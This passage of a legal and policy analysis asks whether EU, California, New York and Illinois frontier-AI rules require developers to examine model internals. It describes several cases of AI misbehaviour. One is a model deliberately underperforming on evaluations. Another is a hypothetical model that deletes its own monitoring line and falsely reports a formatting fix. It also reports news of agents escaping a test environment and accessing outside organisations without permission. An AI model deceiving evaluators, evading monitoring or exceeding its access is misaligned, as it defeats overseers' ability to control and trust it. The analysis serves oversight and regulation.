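Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and Appendix 3.2 sets the same standard for techniques to minimise deception. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available. A company therefore cannot defend its methods just by showing that its competitors use them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft with companies' public documents. Surveys of company practice like this one are better evidence of best practice than of the state of the art.

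Nobody has an authoritative answer to how far this standard extends, but EU lawyers have a settled method for such questions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies it to a different commitment, starting with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considering the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose of the provision. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. The same method gives arguments on both sides here.

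Three arguments support a duty to use interpretability. The definition of the state of the art refers to research, and interpretability is an active field of research on these models. The glossary defines a model evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk, and does not suggest that it has to work through inputs and outputs. The provision on access to activations and gradients would make little sense if the drafters had expected evaluators to study only outputs.

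The strongest support comes from the purpose of Appendix 3.2, which is to minimise the risk of deception with techniques at the forefront of research. The glossary's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. If a model fails 90 of 100 hacking tasks, it could be weak, or it could be strong and holding back, and the score is the same either way. The appendix's examples all try to draw out more ability, through more computing power per answer, better tools and prompts, or further training. If these fail to raise the score, testers still cannot be certain that the model was trying. If researchers can show that a probe on the model's activations separates the two cases more reliably, a company that ignores the probe is no longer serving the appendix's purpose. The Code also says it should be interpreted according to its purpose, so that it stays effective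 as the technology develops.

The stronger objection to a duty to examine a model's internals is that the Code requires evaluations to be reproducible and accurate. Two teams could reasonably disagree about what a pattern found by a sparse autoencoder represents, so a company that takes this standard seriously could refuse to rely on the method. Another objection is that Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols and tools", and interpretability has few of either. This objection is weaker because Annex XI allows other methods where public protocols are lacking.

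The surrounding text supports the same reading. The drafters gave long lists of examples for evaluation and elicitation (drawing out what a model can do) but included interpretability in neither, although their reference to activations shows that they knew what it needs. The obligation also applies to the evaluation, and the company chooses the technique. There may be several leading ways to test for cyberattack skills, and a company that uses an excellent simulated network meets the standard without also using all the others. Proportionality matters too, since it would be harsh to fine a company for omitting a method that the Code never names.

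Companies' reported practices are consistent with this narrower view. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' practices with Appendix 3.2 and lists, as examples of compliance, the same adjustments to computing power, tools, training and prompts that appear in the appendix. One practice it records is a "pass@5" score, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of five attempts. This helps in testing an unreliable model but is much less useful if the model deliberately fails all five times.

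The narrower reading, that a signatory does not breach the Code merely because it has done no interpretability work, is more convincing as a general rule. The case for a duty to do such work is considerably stronger for deception, and it depends on evidence that will change. Once a published method detects deliberate underperformance better than elicitation alone and other teams have reproduced the result, a company testing for loss of control would find it hard to explain why it left the method out. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions in assessing risk, so the AI Office could ask for that explanation. The question could also arise after a model is on sale, because Measure 7.6 lists a material improvement in the state of the art of evaluation as an example of a reason to update a Model Report.

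Even this duty would be limited. A probe can indicate that a model is holding back without showing how the model came to do so or what else it might conceal. The company would have to produce some evidence from the model's internals about one kind of behaviour but could leave the rest unexplained.

### Why the Act's rules on explanation do not fill the gap

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems have stronger language about explanation. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Article 86 gives people harmed by certain decisions a right to an explanation from the organisation that made the decision.

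These articles apply to different products and protect different people. A high-risk system is a finished product, while a general-purpose model is a component that someone might build into one. The Code's safety chapter applies to model developers, not system developers.

Suppose a software company builds a tool for ranking applicants on top of a systemic-risk model, and an employer uses it to reject someone. Under Article 13, the software company has to tell the employer how to interpret the ranking, including its known limits. Under Article 86, the employer has to explain to the applicant what part the tool played and what mattered most in the decision. Under Article 53, the model's developer has to give the software company documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations. None of the three has to find out how the network arrived at the ranking.

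The risks that put a model in the top tier may also arise where no such decision exists. When a person gets help with a nerve agent, no employer or bank has made a decision about him, and the people he might harm have no decision they can ask to have explained. The same is true when a model disables its own monitoring inside the company that built it.

Official descriptions of the Act can blur the distinction between documenting a model and understanding how it works inside. In its questions and answers about general-purpose models, the European Commission calls it crucial that developers "ensure a good understanding of their models along the entire AI value chain". Developers are to do this through technical documentation, so that other companies can integrate the models and meet their own obligations.

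The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties. Christoph describes an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that was to move them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The EU adopted it in the summer of 2026 and left the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged.

### What the AI Office can find out for itself

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had powers to examine models more deeply than developers must examine them on their own. As a first step, the EU AI Act's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission request the documents a developer has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That could include interpretability results the company has already produced, if they bear on a systemic risk. The article seems less likely to let the Commission demand an explanation that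 nobody has worked out.

If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

Source code alone would show how the software runs the model, but little about what the model has learned. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also ask for the weights, access to the hosting infrastructure and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Its access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can access, and it can require the developer to switch off logging that would show what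 the evaluators were doing. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

With that access, an expert could run the experiment described earlier on the refusal of a nerve agent request. The EU therefore has the legal means to gather evidence from a model's internals, but the Commission and its experts would have to do the work. The developer has to provide access free of technical obstacles, which it can do without knowing what the evaluators will find.

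It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough people for this. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cited a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that the EU increase its staff for supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

If the AI Office finds a breach or a serious risk, the Commission can request measures from the developer, up to withdrawing or recalling the model. It can accept binding commitments instead. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. Failing to understand how a model works inside would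 not be an infringement by itself, so the Commission would have to tie it to a breach of an existing duty, such as inadequate evaluation or failure to reduce a risk.

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. The later date may be that of the announcement, since Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

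According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set covered how a model works inside, although a company's answer on external evaluation could reveal whether its evaluators had access to the model's activations.

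The requests followed incidents that raised questions about why a model behaved as it did. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI about an agent that left its test environment and broke into the platform Hugging Face, and to Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews also reported that the office had found the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient, and that legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers such cases.

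The Commission was still reviewing replies in October, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which noted that a request does not imply an infringement. None of these accounts reports a fine or an evaluation under Article 92, but the Commission appears to be preparing for evaluations. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. The Commission would not say which models it meant to examine.

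## What California and other US states ask

Under SB 53, large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can seek a fine if they don't. California officials cannot demand a model's weights or test a model themselves, so they depend on the companies' own policies. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers wrote that they intended to create more transparency, but that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care".

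### The harms that count

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

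The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone can find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A model that repeats a textbook's account of how nerve agents affect the body therefore does not create a catastrophic risk under the law. The EU's definition is much wider. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules, concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law.

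Evidence from a model's internals would be most useful for the last of the three, evading control. An expert can judge whether a model gives dangerous help with weapons by reading its answers, but a model that would evade control if given the opportunity may show no sign of it in ordinary use.

### What a large developer has to put in writing

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Several concern the running of the company, such as internal governance, security for unreleased weights and the process for updating the framework. Others concern risk more directly:

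- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards that follow from assessing a model against those thresholds
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- the ways in which the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- the risks of using a model inside the company, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms"

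A company can meet SB 53's requirement to describe its approach to outside evaluation by saying that it decides case by case whether to use outside evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, normally requires signatories to appoint them.

Unlike the Code, SB 53 also does not require evaluations to be state of the art. Its nearest provision requires a company to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The EU argument for a duty to use new interpretability methods therefore fails in California, because a method would first have to become accepted practice across the industry. Even then, the company would only have to describe its approach to incorporating it.

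When a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer has to give only basic product information: the release date, the languages and kinds of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can put all of this in a system card, a longer document that many developers already publish with a model.

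The transparency report has to cover only the assessments the company conducted under its framework. If the company's researchers study a model's activations as a separate project, the report doesn't have to include their results.

The rule on internal use is broader. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. If researchers examined the activations of a model that writes code for the company and concluded that it was likely to get around its monitoring and cause catastrophic harm, their study would arguably be such an assessment, whether or not the company's framework mentions interpretability. But the company has no duty to carry out such a study, and the public would not see the summary, which is exempt from California's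 public records law.

Companies can also remove material from the documents they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### When a model deceives its developer

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about; and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Such behaviour does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed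 to elicit it.

Suppose a company uses a model to maintain its software. While tidying a settings file, the model deletes the line that makes a monitor record the model's commands, then reports that it fixed some formatting. Three weeks later, a security engineer notices that the records stop on that day. She has the edit and the model's false report, but she doesn't know whether the model was hiding its actions or careless.

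She could investigate by running the job 200 times, leaving the file as it was in 100 runs and replacing the monitor's line with a harmless one in the same place in the other 100. If the model deletes the monitor's line 40 times and the harmless line 38 times, it is probably just careless with files. If the counts are 40 and 2, something about the monitor is prompting the deletion. This is good behavioural evidence, provided the model does not act differently because it recognises the repeated job as a test.

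The false report is harder to explain without looking inside the model. The model may have lost track of what it had changed. Researchers could train a probe to check whether the model's activations still contained information about the deletion when it wrote the report. If they did, forgetting would be a less likely explanation, but the omission could still have been unintentional.

SB 53 does not require the repeated runs or the probe. The company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use. The company may amend the report if it later learns more, but doesn't have to. The EU's Code goes further by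 requiring a root cause analysis, to the best of the signatory's knowledge.

SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins only when the company discovers an incident, so a deception that the developer never detects goes unreported. The company's framework must describe how it identifies incidents, but the company chooses the method. A weekly review of monitoring records would be enough, even if the model could edit them.

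The definition also excludes some alarming events. The AI Office wrote to OpenAI about an agent that left its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. If nobody is hurt, California counts such a break-in as a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its own developer to get past controls or monitoring and the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Investigators might be able to establish deception from logs alone if the model had falsified them. If it had simply used a gap in the controls, they would have to decide whether it had deceived anyone.

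### Holding a company to its own framework

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and failing to comply with the framework is itself a violation. If a company promises interpretability in its framework, SB 53 can therefore make it compulsory for that company alone.

A hypothetical developer, Alder, might state in its framework that before each release its researchers will train a probe on the new model's activations to detect deliberate underperformance, and that the committee deciding on release will consider the results. Another, Birch, might state that it invests in interpretability research and will draw on it where appropriate. If both release a model without looking at its activations, Alder has broken the law, but Birch almost certainly has not, because it can say that the research was not yet appropriate. A third company whose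 framework does not mention interpretability would have no obligation to use it.

The promise would bind Alder only to what it wrote. If the framework set no standard of accuracy, a poor probe would fulfil the promise as well as a good one. Alder could also withdraw the promise. A company has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version with a justification, so Alder might drop the probe test on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the published text binds the company until a new one replaces it. That seems the better reading of a law about published commitments, but the statute does not settle the point.

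SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers must not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. If Alder skipped the probe and its transparency report claimed otherwise, it would break this rule as well. The rule does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that announced, after extensive behavioural testing, that its model would never resist oversight might be protected even if it was wrong. Its defence would be much weaker if its own researchers had seen contrary evidence in the model's activations.

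Only the attorney general can sue for a fine under SB 53, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for a large developer, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million for the latter company. SB 53 sets fines only for large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and avoid false statements.

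Under these rules, Alder takes on a legal risk that Birch avoids, even if the two companies do identical research. A company that already inspects its models before release therefore has some reason to leave that work out of its framework or describe it as an aspiration. On the other hand, a specific promise may reassure customers and regulators, and a company confident that it will do the work anyway risks little by making one. Still, the law is better suited to holding a company to work it has already decided to do than to persuading it to start.

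### Employees who find something

Evidence from a model's internals may be known to only a few researchers, and SB 53 gives some of them a way to report it. A frontier developer cannot forbid covered employees to report certain information to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

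SB 53, as archived by AGORA, defines a covered employee as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for deception before release would qualify. One who studies how models do arithmetic and happens to find something worrying might not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a violation.

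Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates on its investigation to the employee who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the employee accuses. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons.

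This kind of evidence might still fall short of reasonable cause. A single probe that flags a model as deceptive may be wrong, and a researcher who knows that may doubt whether she has reasonable cause. Her case would be stronger if a second method gave the same result, or if the model's behaviour changed as predicted when she suppressed the pattern the probe had detected.

### New York's version

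New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment brought the act close to SB 53. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

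*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as California's law, and the same list of subjects for the framework. One difference is that a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, which leaves less room for a general statement of attitude. The act also makes failure to follow the framework a violation, so Alder's promise would bind it in New York as well.

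New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. In the case of the deleted monitor line, the engineer might have to report before finishing her repeated runs. The state would get a warning sooner, but probably before anyone knew why the model acted as it did.

The RAISE Act also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements for information that would "facilitate safety and transparency". It could plausibly use this power to make large developers report what they have learned from a model's internals before release. Requiring them to do the research would be harder, because the clause concerns information and the rest of the act contains no duty to investigate internals.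 California's Office of Emergency Services has a much narrower power to accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's.

New York has no whistleblower protections like SB 53's, according to CSIS. An early version of its bill required developers to use outside evaluators, but the state dropped that requirement, which had met fierce opposition. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Both states require large developers to describe how they use third parties and to disclose how much those parties were involved in assessing each model, but developers can choose not to use them.

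### What the auditors have to examine

Illinois was the first state to require outside scrutiny. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions, thresholds and structure as very similar to those of the California and New York laws. Large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

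From 1 January 2028, developers covered by Illinois's AI safety law must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also calls this a "compliance audit" and notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. CSIS groups the audit with third-party evaluations of models, but the law firms' description suggests that the auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations rather than testing its models.

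At the imaginary company Alder, an auditor could ask for the records of the probe test, including the date, the model version and the release committee's minutes. She might find that the researchers had trained the probe on an earlier version and never checked it on the released one. At Birch, the other imaginary company, she could check only whether the company does some interpretability research.

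The act also sets access, reporting, retention and publication requirements for the audits, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Access could help an auditor verify a promise such as Alder's, but if the company has promised nothing about activations, a compliance audit gives her no reason to study them. The audit therefore makes specific promises more credible and gives companies slightly more reason to keep them.

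California passed two laws on auditing in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. The first, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody can offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). "Internal" here means internal to the company, so an auditor might check who can approve a release and whether staff followed the approval process, without examining how the model works inside.

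AB 1405's rules would probably apply to an auditor that a company hired to check its compliance with its SB 53 framework, because state law requires the company to follow the framework. They might not apply to a laboratory that studied the company's model for signs of deception, since it would be assessing the model and not the company's controls. It could be hard to tell whether the rules apply when the framework itself promises a study of the model, as Alder's does.

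AB 1405 would still help with such a promise. The audit team must collectively have the specialised expertise that the subject requires, so a team checking Alder's probe tests would need someone who understands probes. The auditor's report must also record the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the information, systems or access available, such as any left by Alder refusing to show its activation data. The report goes to the company, though, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

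AB 1405 also bars auditors from assessing their own work, and anyone who had a material role in the subject of an audit while employed by the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. These independence rules could make interpretability harder to audit, because the people best able to judge a company's methods may have recently worked there.

The second law, SB 813, concerns independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition by 1 January 2028 and revise them as technology and best practices develop. Applicants propose their own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), so an organisation that specialises in interpretability could seek recognition.

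SB 813 expressly lets companies build and release AI without engaging a verification organisation or undergoing a covered audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that in an earlier draft of the bill, a covered AI audit assessed whether a system or model met minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements. Lawmakers then replaced this with the narrower test of a company's controls. The earlier wording would have made the model's safety the subject of the audit, but it would not have required auditors to look inside a model, because they could have checked minimum safety requirements through behavioural tests.

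The two laws may have more effect later than they do now. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, says California is laying the groundwork for more independent audits and expects other states to follow next year. A legislature that later wanted models' internals examined could use recognised organisations and existing rules on independence. Until then, companies decide whether an outsider looks inside a model, and auditors can hold them to that decision only if the companies have put it in writing.

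### Who can stop a release

None of these state laws lets officials keep a dangerous model off the market, as the European Commission can. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

A company can write its framework to restrict the release of its models. If a developer promised not to release any model that can break into a well-defended network until certain safeguards were in place, and then released one without them, California's attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million. SB 53 itself does not provide for an order to withdraw the model.

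New York forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement must give only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not information about the model's safety. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

The table compares these laws with the EU's rules.

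| Law | Evaluation of the model | Outside checks | Access to internals | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | State-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing | Code signatories must normally appoint external evaluators | Evaluators get activations and gradients where the assessment needs them; the Commission can demand weights | The Commission can keep a model off the market, withdraw it or recall it |
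| California SB 53 | Assessment against thresholds that the developer sets | Optional, with disclosure of how far outsiders took part | No rule | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Assessment against thresholds that the developer sets | Optional, with disclosure of how far outsiders took part | No rule | Only if the developer has not filed its disclosure statement |
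| Illinois SB 315 | Assessment under the developer's own framework | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Auditors have access rights, but their task is to check compliance | No shutdown provision; fines of up to $3 million |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | None | Rules for auditors and verification organisations that developers choose to hire | Auditors must record material gaps in access | None |

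## Why the drafters left understanding out

The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice explained many of their choices in writing, but not why the Code never mentions interpretability. The California legislators who wrote SB 53 did not explain why they left it out either. The available evidence consists of some remarks by the EU drafters about other parts of the Code, explanations from a few people outside the drafting groups, changes between drafts, and companies' written objections.

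### Four versions in eight months

The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Three of the groups wrote the rules for systemic-risk models. Matthias Samwald's group covered risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio's covered technical safeguards and Marietje Schaake's covered companies' internal governance. The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the drafting.

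The experts' first draft, published in November 2024, already called for a Framework and for outside testing of the largest models, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The second draft followed on 19 December (ActuIA, *Code of good practices for general purpose AI*) and the third on 11 March 2025 (CADE, *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission published the final text on 10 July, ten weeks late.

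The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. Commenters had 27 days, over Christmas, to respond to the second draft and 19 days for the third.

The drafters were also short of time. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that the absence of an element, particularly a numerical target, was "a consequence of the time limitations" and not a final decision. Lack of time could explain a gap in December 2024, but it is a weaker explanation by July 2025, after two more rounds of drafting, because adding one more method to a list of examples takes little time.

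### What changed between December and July

Some passages on models' internals became weaker between the second draft and the final text, and others became firmer.

| Subject | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When close scrutiny matters most | Where the risk is substantial, the model has "uncertain capabilities and impacts" or the developer lacks expertise | In proportion to the systemic risk |
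| Research effort | Large developers do exploratory work, with a suggested target of 10% of research hours | Evaluations include open-ended testing; no target |
| Evaluators' access | Developers work towards grey- and white-box access for more evaluators | Evaluators get activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate" |
| State-of-the-art evaluation | Methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best | The forefront of research, beyond best practice |
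| Models that hide their abilities | Developers strive to use methods that minimise the risk | Developers use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise it |
| Accuracy of results | Examples include inspecting transcripts and other outputs | Examples also include reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" |
| Explainability as a source of risk | "Lack of explainability or transparency" | "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" |
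| Interpretability as an example of an evaluation method or safeguard | Not listed | Not listed |

The clause on uncertain capabilities could have mattered most, although it was in the recitals and created no duty. It gave a reason to examine a model more closely when its developer did not know what the model could do, and developers that cannot explain their models are less likely to know this. The third draft kept a similar idea in its drafting principles, which called for stricter measures where there were "uncertain risks of severe harm". In the final text, the recital on proportionality refers only to the size of the risk. But uncertainty still counts towards the safety margin, and another recital calls for precaution where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment.

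The December target for exploratory research was the closest the drafts came to a duty to investigate. At a company with 500 full-time researchers, 10% of research hours would have equaled the work of 50 people. The company could have assigned some of them to interpretability, but it could also have met the target with open-ended red-teaming alone. The chairs removed all such numerical targets from the third draft and wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

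Under the second draft, from December, signatories would have worked towards giving more evaluators white-box access, or grey-box access (partial access, for example to logits), after weighing the benefits against the security risks. Under the final text, from July, companies should give access now, but only where an evaluation needs it, and they do not commit to widening it over time. The final wording is better for evaluators who already have a method that requires activations, but less useful than the draft for those hoping to develop one.

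The new definition of the state of the art also favours interpretability. Under the December definition, a company could have dismissed a new technique because most safety researchers did not yet rank it among the best. The final text makes that harder.

### How far Article 55 reaches

The Code helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, so its drafters could not create duties that have no basis in the Act. The chairs wrote in the second draft that the Act's provisions were their main guide on scope. In their closing statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they mentioned "challenging legal constraints" but did not name the constraints or the proposals they had ruled out.

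A commenter outside the drafting groups did apply the legal argument to interpretability, in a discussion under *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post's author, apparently a lawyer turned AI safety researcher, complained that the safety section of the Code's third draft did not mention interpretability even in connection with explainability. The commenter, apparently named Ariel, replied that evaluations are in the Code mainly because they are in the Act, and added that "Prescribing interpretability isn't something the code can do".

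This is Ariel's well-informed opinion, not the drafters' own account. Ariel belonged to an organisation that had supported the Code and referred to the chairs and vice-chairs as other people. The post also came after the 30 March deadline for written comments on the Code's third draft. It urged readers to respond to a consultation open until 22 May, but that one was about the Commission's guidelines on which models the Act covers.

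The legal argument is right that Article 55 does not support a general duty to understand models, because the article concerns evaluating and reducing systemic risks. But a measure could require evidence from a model's internals about one systemic risk, such as the model deceiving its evaluators. Article 55 does not mention such evidence, but the drafters required other things it does not mention, including forecasts of when a developer will have a model in a higher risk tier, 256-bit encryption of model weights and, normally, outside evaluators.

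The drafters knew that some companies thought they had overstepped. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned company submission, argued that compulsory outside assessment "goes beyond the scope of the AI Act", because Recital 114 lets developers choose between internal and external testing. The drafters kept the requirement in the final text but exempted companies that search for qualified outside evaluators and find none. They were therefore willing to read Article 55 broadly when they thought a measure was worthwhile.

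If the Code's limits come from the Act, part of the explanation must lie with the Act's negotiators. The European Parliament had proposed something closer to an understanding requirement. Article 28b of its negotiating position, adopted in June 2023, would have required developers of foundation models (an earlier term for general-purpose models) to design them for appropriate levels of predictability, interpretability, safety and other qualities. Developers would have shown this through methods such as model evaluation, documented analysis and extensive testing. The final Act replaced that article with tiers and the duties in Articles 53 and 55, neither of which contains the word "interpretability". The Act's recitals do not explain the change.

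The Parliament's wording would have been hard to enforce because it did not say what level was appropriate or how to measure it. But it shows that EU legislators had considered a rule on interpretability two years before the Code was finished, so the omission cannot be explained by nobody having thought of it.

### Results instead of methods

The drafters came closest to giving a reason in a note on safety mitigations in the second draft of the Code. Some respondents had asked for more detail about which safeguards it required. The drafters answered that the field "has few established solutions that are known to work", so they had listed safeguards for developers to consider. They preferred what they called an outcome-based approach, in which developers reduce each risk to an acceptable level by whatever means work, because a fixed set of mitigations might become outdated or even "actively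 counterproductive".

The note covers safeguards such as output filters and refusal training. The drafters did not apply it to evaluations or mention model internals, so extending it to interpretability is an inference, though Ariel also described the Code as outcome-based when explaining why interpretability was missing.

The drafters gave no example of a counterproductive rule, but a rule on interpretability could easily be one. Suppose the law required every developer to run a particular probe for deception and to release a model only if the probe detected none. A company's new model triggers the probe in 60 of 1,000 test conversations, so the company adjusts the training until the number falls to zero. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to represent deception in a form that the probe does not detect. In the second case, the company has complied, but the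 rule has removed a warning sign without removing the danger.

This is a good argument against naming one method and fixing a pass mark. It does not rule out requiring evidence from a model's internals, because the law could describe the result and leave the method open. The final Code already does something similar for deception, since signatories must minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators but can choose the technique. A further rule could have required companies to show whether a poor score on a dangerous task reflects inability or deliberate underperformance, using probes, further training or a better method developed later.

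The drafters did name methods in some places, as in their detailed rules for protecting a model's weights, though a company may depart from many of those rules if it achieves the same objective another way. They seem to have prescribed methods where an established practice existed and otherwise offered examples. That would explain why interpretability is not compulsory, but then one would expect to find it among the examples.

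### Whether the research was ready

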